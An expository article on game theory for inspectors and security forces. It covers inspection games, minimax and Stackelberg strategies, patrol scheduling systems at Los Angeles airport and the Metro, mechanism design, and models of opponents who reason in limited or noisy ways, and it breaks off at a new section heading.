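# Game theory for adversarial agents, and where its standard tools fail

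## What a game is, and what the analyst has to assume

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It became a field of its own in 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Economists, political scientists, biologists, computer scientists and military planners now use it, some to predict what the parties to a conflict will do and others to advise one of the parties.

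Much of this work concerns adversaries, such as a tax office and a taxpayer with something to hide, or arms inspectors and a state that may be breaking a treaty. The analyst describes the conflict and calculates from that description. This causes problems when an opponent foresees the rules and acts in a way the description left out. Theorists disagree about what goes wrong then, and the debate is easier to follow after working through one small game by hand.

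A game, in the technical sense, describes a conflict or joint problem by its players, their possible moves, their payoffs and what each player knows. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. When chance plays a part, the analyst multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results to get an expected payoff. The players are the people or organizations whose decisions matter to one another. *The Rules of the Game*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen, 2005), treats anyone who merely reacts in a predictable way, such as the customers of two competing dry cleaners, as part of the surroundings rather than as a player.

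Decision theory is enough for a decision that involves no opponent. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1989) compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be nearby. People's decisions don't change the chance of rain, but the police have less reason to patrol when drivers obey the speed limit. Tsebelis uses the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a thinking opponent like the weather, after the castaway who believed he was alone until he found a footprint.

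### An inspection game

An inspection game is played between an inspector who can make only a limited number of checks and a party tempted to break a rule. According to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), analysts first studied these games in the 1960s for arms control and disarmament, and later applied them to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2014) adds fare evasion and homeland security to these applications.

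One version has a single inspector and a single regulated party, which could be a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. Complying gives the regulated party 0. Breaking the rule gives it 10 if the inspector does not check and −40 if the inspector does. The inspector loses 2 by checking and 20 if a violation goes unchecked. A check always uncovers any violation and prevents the harm, so the inspector loses only 2 when it checks a violation. Each cell below lists the regulated party's payoff first and the inspector's second.

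| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated party complies | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Regulated party violates | −40, −2 | 10, −20 |

Each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. (An inspector who could announce a checking rate beforehand and stick to it would do better, but that is a different game.) The numbers in the table are common knowledge, which means that both players know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

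A strategy is a complete plan of what a player does in every situation the game allows. Here each player makes one choice and observes nothing beforehand, so a strategy is a single move. In longer games, a strategy can cover several moves and depend on what the player has observed. Von Stengel, for example, analyses an inspector who must spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, against a party who can count the visits. One strategy for that party is to comply while the inspector has visits left and then violate.

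A best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. If the inspector checks, the regulated party's best response is to comply, for a payoff of 0 instead of −40. If the party complies, the inspector's best response is to stay at home, losing 0 instead of 2. If the inspector stays at home, the party's best response is to violate, for a payoff of 10 instead of 0. If the party violates, the inspector's best response is to check, losing 2 instead of 20. This leads back to the first case, so in every cell of the table one player would have done better with a different strategy.

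A Nash equilibrium is a stable set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among their plans at random with probabilities they set.

To find the equilibrium of the inspection game, let *q* be the probability that the inspector checks and *p* the probability that the regulated party violates. A player who strictly preferred one move would always make it, so a player mixes only when both moves have the same expected payoff. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mixed and Continuous Strategies*, calls the resulting procedure the payoff-equating method. For the regulated party, complying is worth 0, and violating is worth

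10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*.

The two are equal when *q* = 10/50 = 0.2. For the inspector, checking is worth −2 whatever the other party does, and not checking is worth −20*p*, so these are equal when *p* = 2/20 = 0.1.

So the inspector checks one time in five and the regulated party violates one time in ten. Neither can gain by changing, because given these probabilities the regulated party expects 0 from either move and the inspector expects −2. The inspector's loss of 2 consists of 0.4 for checks and 1.6 for harm from the 8% of cases in which a violation occurs and nobody checks. The game has no other equilibrium. If the inspector checked more often than one time in five, the regulated party would always comply, and the inspector would have no reason to check. If the inspector checked less often, the regulated party would always violate, and the inspector would want to check every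 time.

Each player is indifferent between the two moves in this solution, so their own payoffs give them no reason to pick exactly these probabilities. An inspector might draw lots to keep the schedule unpredictable. It is harder to imagine a firm doing so, and many analysts prefer to read the 0.1 as meaning that one firm in ten violates. Tsebelis offers other ways to reach the same numbers. If each player is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, the frequencies approach the equilibrium as the uncertainty shrinks. He also argues that players who simply switch to whichever move has had the higher payoff will end up there. This doesn't always hold, since players who all switched at once would cycle through the best responses forever.

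### Why a higher penalty leaves the violation rate alone

Now suppose the legislator doubles the penalty, so that a checked violation gives the regulated party −80. Most people would expect fewer violations, as would a reader of the economist Gary Becker. *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game* (Spengler, 2012) summarises Becker's 1968 model of crime as recommending very high penalties and very little detection effort.

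With the penalty doubled, the regulated party is indifferent when 10(1 − *q*) − 80*q* = 0, which gives *q* = 10/90 = 1/9, so the checking rate falls from 20% to about 11%. The inspector still compares −2 with −20*p*. Neither depends on the penalty, so the violation rate *p* stays at 0.1.

This is because each player's equilibrium probability is the one that makes the *other* player indifferent. The violation rate therefore depends on the inspector's payoffs, and the checking rate depends on the regulated party's. Just after the change, the inspector still checks one time in five, so violating is worth 8 − 16 = −8 and the regulated party complies. An inspector who keeps finding nothing has no reason to keep losing 2 on each check and cuts back. Once the checking rate drops below 1/9, violating becomes worthwhile again. An analyst who stops at the first step, with the checking rate still at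 20%, commits the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

Neither player gains from the reform. The inspector's spending on checks falls from 0.4 to about 0.22, but slightly more violations go unchecked, so the loss from those rises from 1.6 to about 1.78 and the total stays at 2. Rewarding good behaviour would not reduce violations either. If the payoff for complying were 5 instead of 0 under the original penalty, the checking rate would fall to 0.1 and the violation rate would stay the same. Tsebelis concludes that reducing violations requires changing the monitor's payoffs. In this game, halving the cost of a check from 2 to 1 halves the violation rate to 0.05.

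Tsebelis proves the result for any payoffs that produce the same circle of best responses, but it fails without that circle. If the penalty is so mild that the regulated party is better off violating even when checked, it always violates, and raising the penalty enough to reverse that does change its behaviour. Tsebelis makes this distinction for economic sanctions that cost the target country less than it gains by misbehaving.

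The result drew a good deal of criticism, but Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that his main complaint, against analysing policy as if only one side were making decisions, had survived it. Small changes in the description of the game can, however, overturn the penalty result itself. Spengler adds a third player, so that a briber decides whether to bribe, an official decides whether to return the favour, and an inspector decides whether to look. When all three randomise, a higher penalty on the official for returning the favour reduces completed corruption, but a higher penalty on the briber increases it. The inspection rate has to stay at the level that keeps the official indifferent, so the briber will go on bribing only if officials return the favour more often.

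*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows for checks that miss some violations. If a check in the game above found a violation only half the time, and a missed violation did its full harm of 20, the equilibrium checking rate would double to 0.4 and the violation rate to 0.2.

Field studies of how penalties affect crime have produced conflicting results, so Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the effect in a laboratory in Leipzig. Half of their 196 subjects could steal money from one another and the other half could pay to inspect them, over 15 rounds with a low punishment and 15 with a high one. In equilibrium, the inspection rate would have been 83% under low punishment and 20% under high punishment, with theft at 50% under both. Inspections fell under high punishment, but by less than predicted.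 Thefts also fell, and the estimated effect on theft was larger than the effect on inspections. The subjects plainly reacted to each other, but not as precisely as the equilibrium requires. They had little time to learn in 15 rounds per condition, and the experiment does not show where longer play would have led. Outside a laboratory, players would also have to work out each other's payoffs, which Rauhut and Junker doubt that people can generally do.

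### What the analyst supplied

The figures 0.2, 0.1 and −2 follow by arithmetic from five things the analyst put in. Rasmusen calls the first four the rules of the game and points out that the modeller must also decide what counts as a player's best strategy.

1. The players. The game has one inspector and one regulated party, and no official who might be for sale. Defenders of standard theory readily admit that an analyst can get this wrong, and answer that the cure is a fuller description of the game.

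2. The full list of their moves. The regulated party complies or violates, and the inspector checks or does not. Theorists of unawareness, the condition of not having a possibility in mind at all, deny that a rule-writer can count on completing such a list, since the other side may have a move that the rule-writer has never thought of.

3. Their payoffs. Somebody decided that an unchecked violation costs the inspector 20, and the violation rate depends directly on that figure. Rasmusen remarks that working out the payoffs is often the hardest part of modelling a real situation, and defenders of standard theory would look here, too, for the mistake behind a failed prediction.

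4. What each player knows. Both know the table, and neither sees the other's choice before acting. Work on program equilibrium drops the second condition and studies players who act through programs that can read one another. Research on learning raises a different doubt, whether rational players can come to predict each other at all, even after long experience of the same opponent.

5. How each player chooses. Both play best responses, and each has the right expectation of what the other will do. Those who prefer to model the opponent directly reject this assumption and estimate from behaviour how people really choose, for instance with quantal response, in which a player takes better options more often but not always.

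When a model gives no usable prediction, Rasmusen prefers to change the description of the game rather than the rule the players use to choose. He explains that economists expect models to differ in their descriptions, and that a reader who finds an important part of the game hidden in the definition of equilibrium is likely to feel tricked.

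## The case that standard theory is enough when the game is fully described

Rasmusen holds the orthodox view that it is better to change the description of the game than the rule of choice. On this view, when game theory seems to fail, the analyst has usually written down the wrong game, for instance by having two parties choose at the same time when one of them moved first. Once the analyst corrects the mistake, the ordinary tools should work again.

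Defenders of this position can cite several strong results about what a player can guarantee in a fully described game. The oldest requires no assumption about how the opponent thinks.

### A guarantee against any opponent

John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. It applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's equal loss, with two players and finitely many moves. Let *a*ᵢⱼ be the amount the first player wins from the second when the first makes move *i* and the second makes move *j*. Let *x* and *y* be their mixed strategies. Then

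max over *x* of min over *y* of Σ *x*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ = min over *y* of max over *x* of Σ *x*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ*y*ⱼ.

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee itself if it chooses its probabilities first and the opponent then makes the most damaging reply. The right side is the lowest the second player can keep the first player's winnings if the second player chooses first. With mixed strategies the two numbers are equal, so choosing first is no disadvantage. Game theorists call this number the value of the game.

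Suppose a guard can watch one of two airport terminals and an attacker can strike one. An attack on the guarded terminal achieves nothing. An attack on the unguarded terminal makes the defender lose 12 at the large terminal or 4 at the small one, and the attacker gains the same amount. If the guard watches the large terminal with probability *c*, the defender loses 12(1 − *c*) on average from an attack there and 4*c* from an attack on the small terminal. Both losses equal 3 when *c* = 3/4. The attacker can also guarantee an average gain of 3 by striking the large terminal with probability 1/4, so 3 is the value of the game.

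The defender can rely on this figure without a model of the attacker. Both attacks cause an average loss of 3, so the loss is the same however the attacker chooses between them. This holds even if the attacker is brilliant, or has watched the airport for years and knows that the probability is exactly 3/4. An attacker's mistakes can only help the defender. If there were also a car park that was worth 2 to each side and never guarded, an attacker who went there would reduce the defender's loss to 2. The guarantee holds only if the attacker can't find out where the guard is standing on the day.

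*Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) traces research on guards and attackers back to von Neumann's zero-sum game of hide-and-seek. Most conflicts between a rule-writer and a regulated party are not zero-sum, however, and in those games playing the equilibrium strategy does not always guarantee the equilibrium payoff. In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the inspector loses 2. But if the regulated party violated every time, an inspector who checked at the equilibrium rate of 0.2 would lose 16.4. The inspector can be certain of losing no more than 2 only by checking every time.

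Checking every time is the inspector's maximin strategy, the one that makes a player's own worst result as good as possible. A minimax strategy keeps the opponent's best result as low as possible. The two are the same in a zero-sum game, because one player's loss is the other's gain. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three targets in which they differ. The attacker values the targets equally, but the defender gains 1 for catching the attacker at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. The minimax strategy guards each target a third of the time, while the maximin strategy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

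### Announcing the strategy first

Now suppose the inspector announces a checking rate before the regulated party acts and cannot change it afterwards. Game theorists call this commitment, and they call the resulting game a Stackelberg game. The player who commits is the leader, and the other is the follower.

Violating is still worth 10 − 50*q* to the regulated party, so it loses nothing by complying at *q* = 0.2 and would lose 0.5 by violating at *q* = 0.21. If it complies, the inspector's only loss is from the checks, which comes to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, or 0.42 at the higher rate. The inspector's loss therefore falls from 2 to 0.4, and violations fall from one in ten to none. The regulated party's expected payoff is still 0.

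The inspector checks about one time in five with or without commitment, but a committed inspector keeps paying for checks that never find anything.

Commitment also changes the effect of a higher penalty. Doubling the penalty to 80 did not change the violation rate or the inspector's loss when the inspector could not commit to a checking rate. If the inspector can commit, the same increase lowers the checking rate needed for compliance to 1/9 and the inspector's loss to about 0.22, still with no violations. This is close to Becker's advice to punish heavily and check little. An orthodox theorist would conclude that an analyst who applied Tsebelis's result to an agency with a fixed and public inspection quota had described the wrong game.

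The usual solution for games with a leader is the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader announces the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given that the follower will choose a best response. If several responses are equally good for the follower, it picks the one that is best for the leader. Without this tie-breaking assumption, the inspection game would have no solution. Every inspection rate above 0.2 secures compliance, but the leader always does better with a slightly lower one, so no rate above 0.2 is the best. In practice, the leader breaks the tie by inspecting at a rate slightly above 0.2.

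Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the leader does at least as well in this equilibrium as in any Nash equilibrium. The leader could always announce its Nash strategy, and the follower's tie-breaking would then give it at least the Nash payoff. They also note that the follower only has to observe the leader's strategy, whereas in a simultaneous-move game it would have to infer that strategy from the leader's payoffs. The leader still has to know the follower's payoffs.

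To compute the leader's strategy, an analyst takes the follower's moves one at a time. For each move, the analyst looks for the probabilities that give the leader the highest payoff, on condition that this move is a best response for the follower. The payoff and the condition are both sums of probabilities times fixed numbers. This makes the problem a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. The inspection game needs two of them:

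- To make the party comply, maximise −2*q* subject to 10 − 50*q* ≤ 0. The answer is *q* = 0.2, with a payoff of −0.4.
- To make the party violate, maximise −2*q* − 20(1 − *q*) subject to 10 − 50*q* ≥ 0. The answer is again *q* = 0.2, with a payoff of −16.4.

The analyst keeps the better answer, −0.4. Both programs give the same rate, so whether the loss is 0.4 or 16.4 depends only on the tie-breaking assumption. A real inspector would be unwise to leave out the small margin that breaks the tie.

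Real patrol problems are much larger. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten identical patrols at 100 targets. But if each patrol can go to any single target, the payoffs depend only on how often each target has a patrol, so the analyst can work with 100 probabilities that add up to at most ten.

### When the attacker may not be watching

Commitment deters only followers who know about it, but undercover officers are hard to observe, and some attackers may not bother with surveillance. A security force that can't tell whether anyone is watching seems to have to choose between its Stackelberg strategy and its Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out when the two differ.

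In their security games, a defender with a limited number of guards faces an attacker who picks one target. Guarding a target always makes an attack there better for the defender and worse for the attacker, though not necessarily by the same amount. Each guard follows a schedule, which can cover several targets. They assume that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them. Under that condition, every strong Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender also cannot pick the wrong Nash strategy, because each one forms an equilibrium with every Nash strategy of the attacker.

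The reason is that both kinds of strategy hold the attacker's best payoff to the lowest level the defender can reach. If a leader's strategy left the attacker with more than that, the defender could do better by guarding all of the attacker's favourite targets more heavily while keeping them the favourites. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, which would now be better guarded. This adjustment may require guarding one target on a schedule less without changing how heavily the others are guarded, which is why the result needs the condition on schedules.

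Patrols at Los Angeles airport meet the condition because each covers a single target. Air marshals' schedules do not, because marshals must fly tours that end where they began. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a game with such tours in which the Stackelberg defender spends half the time on two targets that nobody wants to attack. Guarding the other two targets more often would push the attacker from a target where the defender does well to one where it does badly. If the attacker cannot see the schedule, the defender's choice cannot influence the attack, and the defender's only Nash strategy is to ignore the unattractive targets.

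Stackelberg strategies that are not also Nash strategies seem to be rare when the attacker can strike only once. In sets of 1,000 random games with ten targets, they occurred in fewer than 6% of games, and they disappeared as the number of possible schedules grew.

They were much more common when the attacker could strike two or three targets at once. In one example, the attacker strikes two of three targets and the defender can guard one. The defender loses 11 if the first target is attacked, or 10 if it is guarded. For each of the other two, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker is watching, the defender can guard the first target two thirds of the time, which is just enough to send both attacks elsewhere, and expects to lose 5. If the attacker can't watch, guarding the first target doesn't deter an attack and reduces the loss there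 by only 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, the defender leaves that target open, the attacker always strikes it, and the expected loss is 12.5.

Korzhyk and colleagues leave open what a defender should do in such a game without knowing whether the attacker can observe the defender's strategy. As a starting point, they suggest a larger game in which the attacker observes it with a given probability. This is again the standard remedy, but someone has to supply that probability.

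### Patrols at an airport, a port and a railway

In 2007, police at Los Angeles airport began using ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a program that used a Stackelberg strategy to randomize the places and times of checkpoints on the roads into the airport and of dog patrols in the terminals. The group behind it, led by the computer scientist Milind Tambe, later built a scheduler for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, PROTECT for the US Coast Guard, and TRUSTS for ticket inspectors on the Los Angeles Metro.

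These systems show that the theory can produce schedules that agencies will follow, but it is harder to show that the schedules stop attacks. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an account by the system's developers, ARMOR was especially hard to evaluate because security incidents are rare. Police seized more firearms and drugs after its introduction and used it for another ten years. But there was no comparison airport, so the increase could have had other causes, and seizures don't measure how many terrorists were deterred. In Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016), Tambe called all the applications successful and said they were still in use, but would not go into detail about how they worked.

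The U.S. Coast Guard tested PROTECT in Boston. Tambe, Baldwin and colleagues report in *PROTECT* that the service considered it a success. Their model also allows for attackers who choose imperfectly. The Coast Guard reported that the system had removed recognisable patterns from the patrol schedule and sent more patrols to high-value sites. The program was built to do both, so these results are evidence that it worked as designed and that the old schedules had been predictable. Boston was also a fairly easy test. Defense Media Network reported that the planners chose it partly for its simple and constrained geography.

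Kraus, who worked on the Metro project, concedes in *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) that the evaluation of these systems "could be quite limited". In her view, only TRUSTS had a true field test, because nobody can run a controlled experiment on real terrorists.

Fare evaders are easier to study. The Metro had no ticket barriers, carried about 300,000 riders a day and lost an estimated $5.6 million a year in fares. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial on its Blue line over 21 weekdays in the summer of 2013. A team of two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day. They followed a game-theoretic schedule on 11 days and a uniformly random one on the other 10, without knowing which type they had been given. Earlier fixed schedules could no longer be followed once an officer stopped to write a citation,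 so in this trial a phone app issued a new plan after each interruption.

The officers caught an average of 15.52 people per 30 minutes with the game-theoretic schedules and 9.55 with the random ones, a statistically significant difference. They could override a schedule if they thought another place was more promising. They did so on eight of the ten random days and never with the game-theoretic schedules, so the comparison was with random patrols improved by the officers' judgement.

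This is good evidence that the calculation sent officers to better places, but as Delle Fave and colleagues recognise, it is not evidence about commitment. Riders had no time to learn the patrol probabilities and respond to them, so the trial in effect tested a maximin strategy, which is the same as the Stackelberg strategy in the researchers' zero-sum model. Captures are also an awkward measure of deterrence, because a patrol that deterred everyone would make no captures.

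*Deterrence and fare evasion* (2010) gives some reason to doubt that riders respond as closely as the model requires. It followed a light-rail line for 163 weeks, during which the risk of a ticket check fell by a factor of nearly four, while the risk of a fine for those caught without a ticket rose by a factor of 15. Together, these made a fine almost four times as likely for each evader, yet weekly evasion rates showed no clear trend. However, the city had not publicised its decision to fine more people, so the study provides little evidence of how riders would respond to an announced policy.

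*Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes two further trials on the Los Angeles Metro. In a counter-terrorism exercise, 80 officers patrolled ten stations, first on schedules drawn up by people and then on game-theoretic ones. Observers rated security higher under the game-theoretic schedules on 11 of 12 questions. The exercise had no attackers, and practice may explain part of the difference because the game-theoretic schedules came second. A two-day crime trial led to five citations and two arrests, but had no baseline for comparison.

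Most of the equilibrium-playing programs Kraus built to negotiate with people did badly. She suspects that equilibrium strategies may suit security games better because an attacker makes a single choice, while a negotiator has to make many.

### Designing the rules themselves

So far the rule-writer has chosen a strategy within a given game, but in mechanism design the rule-writer, called the designer, chooses the game itself. The outcome the designer wants depends on things only the participants know, such as what a licence is worth to each bidder or what it would cost each firm to cut pollution. The designer decides what messages the participants can send and what follows from each combination. The participants then play an equilibrium of the resulting game.

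The number of possible rules is unlimited, but economists showed in the 1970s that the designer can ignore most of them. By the revelation principle, any outcome that one set of rules produces in equilibrium can also be achieved by asking participants for their private information under rules that make honesty a best response.

For example, two bidders compete for a licence in a sealed-bid auction, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each knows what the licence is worth to itself and considers every value from 0 to 100 equally likely for the other. In equilibrium, each bids half its value. The designer can replace this with an auction in which bidders report their values and the designer submits half of each report as a bid. A bidder whose value is 60 wins 60% of the time by reporting honestly and pays 30 when it wins, for an expected gain of 0.6 × (60 − 30) = 18. Reporting 50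 or 70 would bring 17.5. Lying to the designer has the same effect as bidding something other than half one's value in the original auction, so it cannot increase a bidder's expected gain.

This result is attractive to a designer worried about people gaming the rules. If bidders shade their bids in equilibrium, the designer can build the shading into the rules and get honest reports with the same outcome. But the designer has to know a great deal about the bidders. Halving their reports is right only because there are two of them, every value is equally likely, and each believes this of the other. The designer also has to be able to commit to the rules, since a seller who has learned that a bidder's value is 60 would like to charge 59.

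Under some rules, the designer needs less information. If the higher bidder pays the other bidder's bid, honesty is a best response whatever the other does, so the designer doesn't need the probabilities. This argument still assumes that bidders act separately. If two bidders can make agreements as well as submit sealed bids, they can agree beforehand that one of them will bid nothing and get the licence for free.

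### How far the guarantees reach

These guarantees hold only for the moves and payoffs in the model. In the airport example, the defender can hold the expected loss to 3 against any attacker who picks a terminal without knowing which one is guarded. An attacker who bribes someone for the daily roster can strike whichever terminal is unguarded, which doubles the expected loss to 6. If the attacker can also wait for a day when the large terminal is unguarded, the loss rises to 12.

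Commitment is also sensitive to errors in the payoffs. Suppose an unchecked violation is worth 12 to the regulated party, but the inspector believes it is worth 10 and announces a checking rate of 0.21. Violating is then worth 12 − 52 × 0.21 = 1.08, so the party violates every time and the inspector loses 16.22 instead of 0.42. A rate of 0.25 would have prevented this and kept the inspector's loss to 0.5. A rule-writer who knows roughly how wrong the estimate might be can therefore guard against the error by checking slightly more often, but often nobody knows even roughly. Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021), in *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, object that work on security games usually assumes the opponent's exact payoffs are known, which they consider infeasible in practice. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *CyGATE*, similarly object that models of cyber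 attack assume fixed strategies and unchanging payoffs, while real attackers adapt.

The standard approach is to include the uncertainty in the game by listing several types of attacker with different payoffs and giving each a probability. This is an improvement, but it works only if the list includes the actual attacker's type. Korzhyk and colleagues also warn that the known exact methods for solving such games are practical only for small games.

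A missing move is harder to allow for. Suppose the regulated party finds a way to hide violations from every check, and a hidden violation is worth 8 after the expense of hiding it, whether or not the inspector comes. Then no checking rate will make the party comply. An analyst who learns of the trick can add a row to the table and solve the new game correctly, but by then the inspector has already announced a rate based on the old game.

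## The case for modelling the opponent instead of assuming equilibrium

An inspector can decide whether to visit a particular firm without working out an equilibrium, using only an estimate of how likely the firm is to violate. That estimate can come from records, an informant or experience of similar firms. In the inspection game, a check costs 2 and an unchecked violation costs 20. If the inspector thinks the firm will violate with probability 5%, skipping the check loses 1 on average, which is less than the check costs. At 15%, skipping it loses 3 on average, so the check is worthwhile.

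In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) proposed that a player in any game should form subjective probabilities about the others' moves and then choose the strategy with the highest expected payoff. A subjective probability is a person's own degree of belief, rather than a known frequency such as that of a fair die. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) explains that Kadane and Larkey treat the other players' rationality as an empirical question. No standard of rationality determines what a player should believe about them.

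Harsanyi (1982), who had worked out how to analyse games in which players don't know each other's payoffs, replied in the same issue of *Management Science*. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, he objected that this approach ignores the information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. An inspector who believes the 5% forecast stays at home. A firm that knows the payoffs and can guess the inspector's belief will then violate, so the forecast turns out badly wrong. Harsanyi added that the theory of rational play helps people form sensible expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

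The value of this information depends on the game. *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities* (Liu and Xiong, 2017) points out that a Nash equilibrium requires both mutual rationality and correct expectations about the other players. Without correct expectations, only the weaker concept of rationalizability remains, which allows any strategy that is a best response to some belief consistent with common knowledge of rationality. In the inspection game, this rules out nothing. The firm may violate because it expects no check, and it may expect no check because it thinks the inspector expects compliance, and so on. Harsanyi's information therefore leaves the inspector free to expect any violation rate from 0 to 100%. It helps more in games where some moves are bad whatever the others do, because a player can rule those moves out.

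Later in the exchange, *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* proposed a middle course between the two positions, using models in which both rational analysis and other influences affect what competitors do. Most work on modelling opponents since then has followed some version of this approach.

### Forecasting how the opponent reasons

Kadane and Larkey left open how a player should arrive at the probabilities. David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed a procedure for this in 2009, called adversarial risk analysis. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) contrasts it with ordinary risk analysis, which also advises only one side but cannot represent an opponent's strategic thinking, and with game theory, which can represent that thinking but assumes common knowledge.

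Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe a defender with possible moves *d* and an attacker with possible moves *a*. Let *u*(*d*, *a*) be the defender's payoff and π(*a*) the defender's probability that the attacker makes move *a*. The defender chooses the *d* that maximises

Σ *u*(*d*, *a*) π(*a*), summed over the attacker's moves.

The hard part is estimating π, the probability of each attacker move. The analyst looks at the decision from the attacker's point of view and treats everything unknown about the attacker's payoffs and beliefs as random. A computer draws one possible attacker, works out that attacker's best move, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which a move comes out best is the estimated probability of that move.

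The analyst can also be unsure how the opponent decides. Banks and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction for a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. A bidder may not know what the book is worth to her rival or how much money he has. She also may not know whether he has calculated an equilibrium or bids some fraction of the most he would pay. Standard theory assumes that he has calculated an equilibrium.

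If the attacker chooses without seeing the defender's move, the analyst also has to model what the attacker believes about the defender. Those beliefs may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Level-k reasoning orders these layers. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent, and so on.

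The inspection game shows why the number of layers matters. Suppose level-0 players pick either move with equal probability. A level-1 inspector expects a violation half the time and checks. A level-1 party expects a check half the time, so it complies, because violating would be worth −15 on average. A level-2 inspector expects compliance and stays at home. A level-3 party expects the inspector to stay at home and violates, so a level-4 inspector checks. The recommended moves keep cycling as the level rises, and a level-2 inspector who meets a level-3 party loses 20.

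Banks and colleagues would stop adding levels of reasoning when the defender lacks the information to go further, and would use a distribution at that point that favours no possibility. They cite studies in which people rarely went beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. This is a reasonable rule for forecasting most people, but an opponent who knows where the analyst stopped can reason one level further.

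The analyst can guard against this by giving some probability to several kinds of opponent. In one example, the defender thinks it equally likely that the opponent plays an equilibrium, does not think strategically, or reasons at level 1. In the inspection game, these three opponents violate with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.2. At that rate, staying at home would lose 4 on average, so the inspector checks.

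Modelling the opponent differs less from Harsanyi's approach than the 1982 exchange suggests. Harsanyi's approach, the standard one, is to list possible types of attacker. Banks and colleagues show that their method gives the same recommendation as his when the attacker sees the defender's move before acting. In that case, their contribution is a way to find the types and their probabilities. The recommendations can differ when both sides choose at the same time, as with unannounced inspections. Banks and colleagues admit that their method takes a lot of work, because each further level of reasoning adds payoffs and probabilities to estimate. The simulated attackers also choose only from moves the analyst has listed.

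### Opponents who make mistakes

These simulated attackers may have odd beliefs, but they calculate their best responses perfectly. Quantal response drops that assumption. In its usual form, called logit, the probability that a player chooses move *j* is

exp(λ*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(λ*U*ₖ),

where *U*ⱼ is the expected payoff of move *j* and the sum runs over all the player's moves. The number λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses completely at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. Because λ multiplies payoffs, its meaning depends on their units, and an estimate from one game doesn't carry over to a game with a different scale.

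Suppose the inspector announces a checking rate *q*. Violating is still worth 10 − 50*q* more than complying, so a logit party violates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10 − 50*q*))).

The table compares a party with a precision of 0.5 with one that always plays a best response and complies when indifferent.

| Announced checking rate | Logit party violates | Inspector's payoff against logit party | Inspector's payoff against best responder |
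|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | −8.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.21 | 44% | −7.34 | −0.42 |
| 0.30 | 7.6% | −1.66 | −0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.7% | −0.88 | −0.80 |

The standard solution, an inspection rate of 0.2, does very badly against the logit party, and adding the small margin that makes a perfect best responder comply hardly helps. A rate of 0.4 is very close to the best choice against the logit party. If the party turns out to be perfectly rational, the extra checks lower the inspector's payoff by only 0.4.

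A wrong estimate of the precision can still lead to large losses. If the true precision were 0.1, the party would violate 27% of the time at a checking rate of 0.4, and the inspector would lose about 4. The best checking rate would then be about 0.78, with a loss of about 1.8.

Imperfect choice also changes the effect of penalties when the inspector cannot commit. Suppose both sides choose at the same time, follow the logit formula with a precision of 0.5, and correctly predict how often the other makes each move. The inspector then checks about 34% of the time and the party violates about 3.2% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 80 lowers the checking rate to about 27% and the violation rate to less than 0.1%. Tsebelis's result therefore depends on exact best responses. The Leipzig experiment is consistent with this.

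Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Best Response* that Nguyen, Yang and colleagues validated quantal response for security games in experiments with human subjects in 2013. They put the typical precision in such studies between 0.5 and 2. Citing the same work, they also report that a rival method, MATCH, can do better when the estimates of people's behaviour are off. MATCH assumes no particular pattern of mistakes and instead limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from a best response. On this account, the experiments support planning for mistakes, but it is less clear whether to rely on the logit formula. The subjects were also volunteers, who may not choose as terrorists or professional criminals do.

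### Ties among targets

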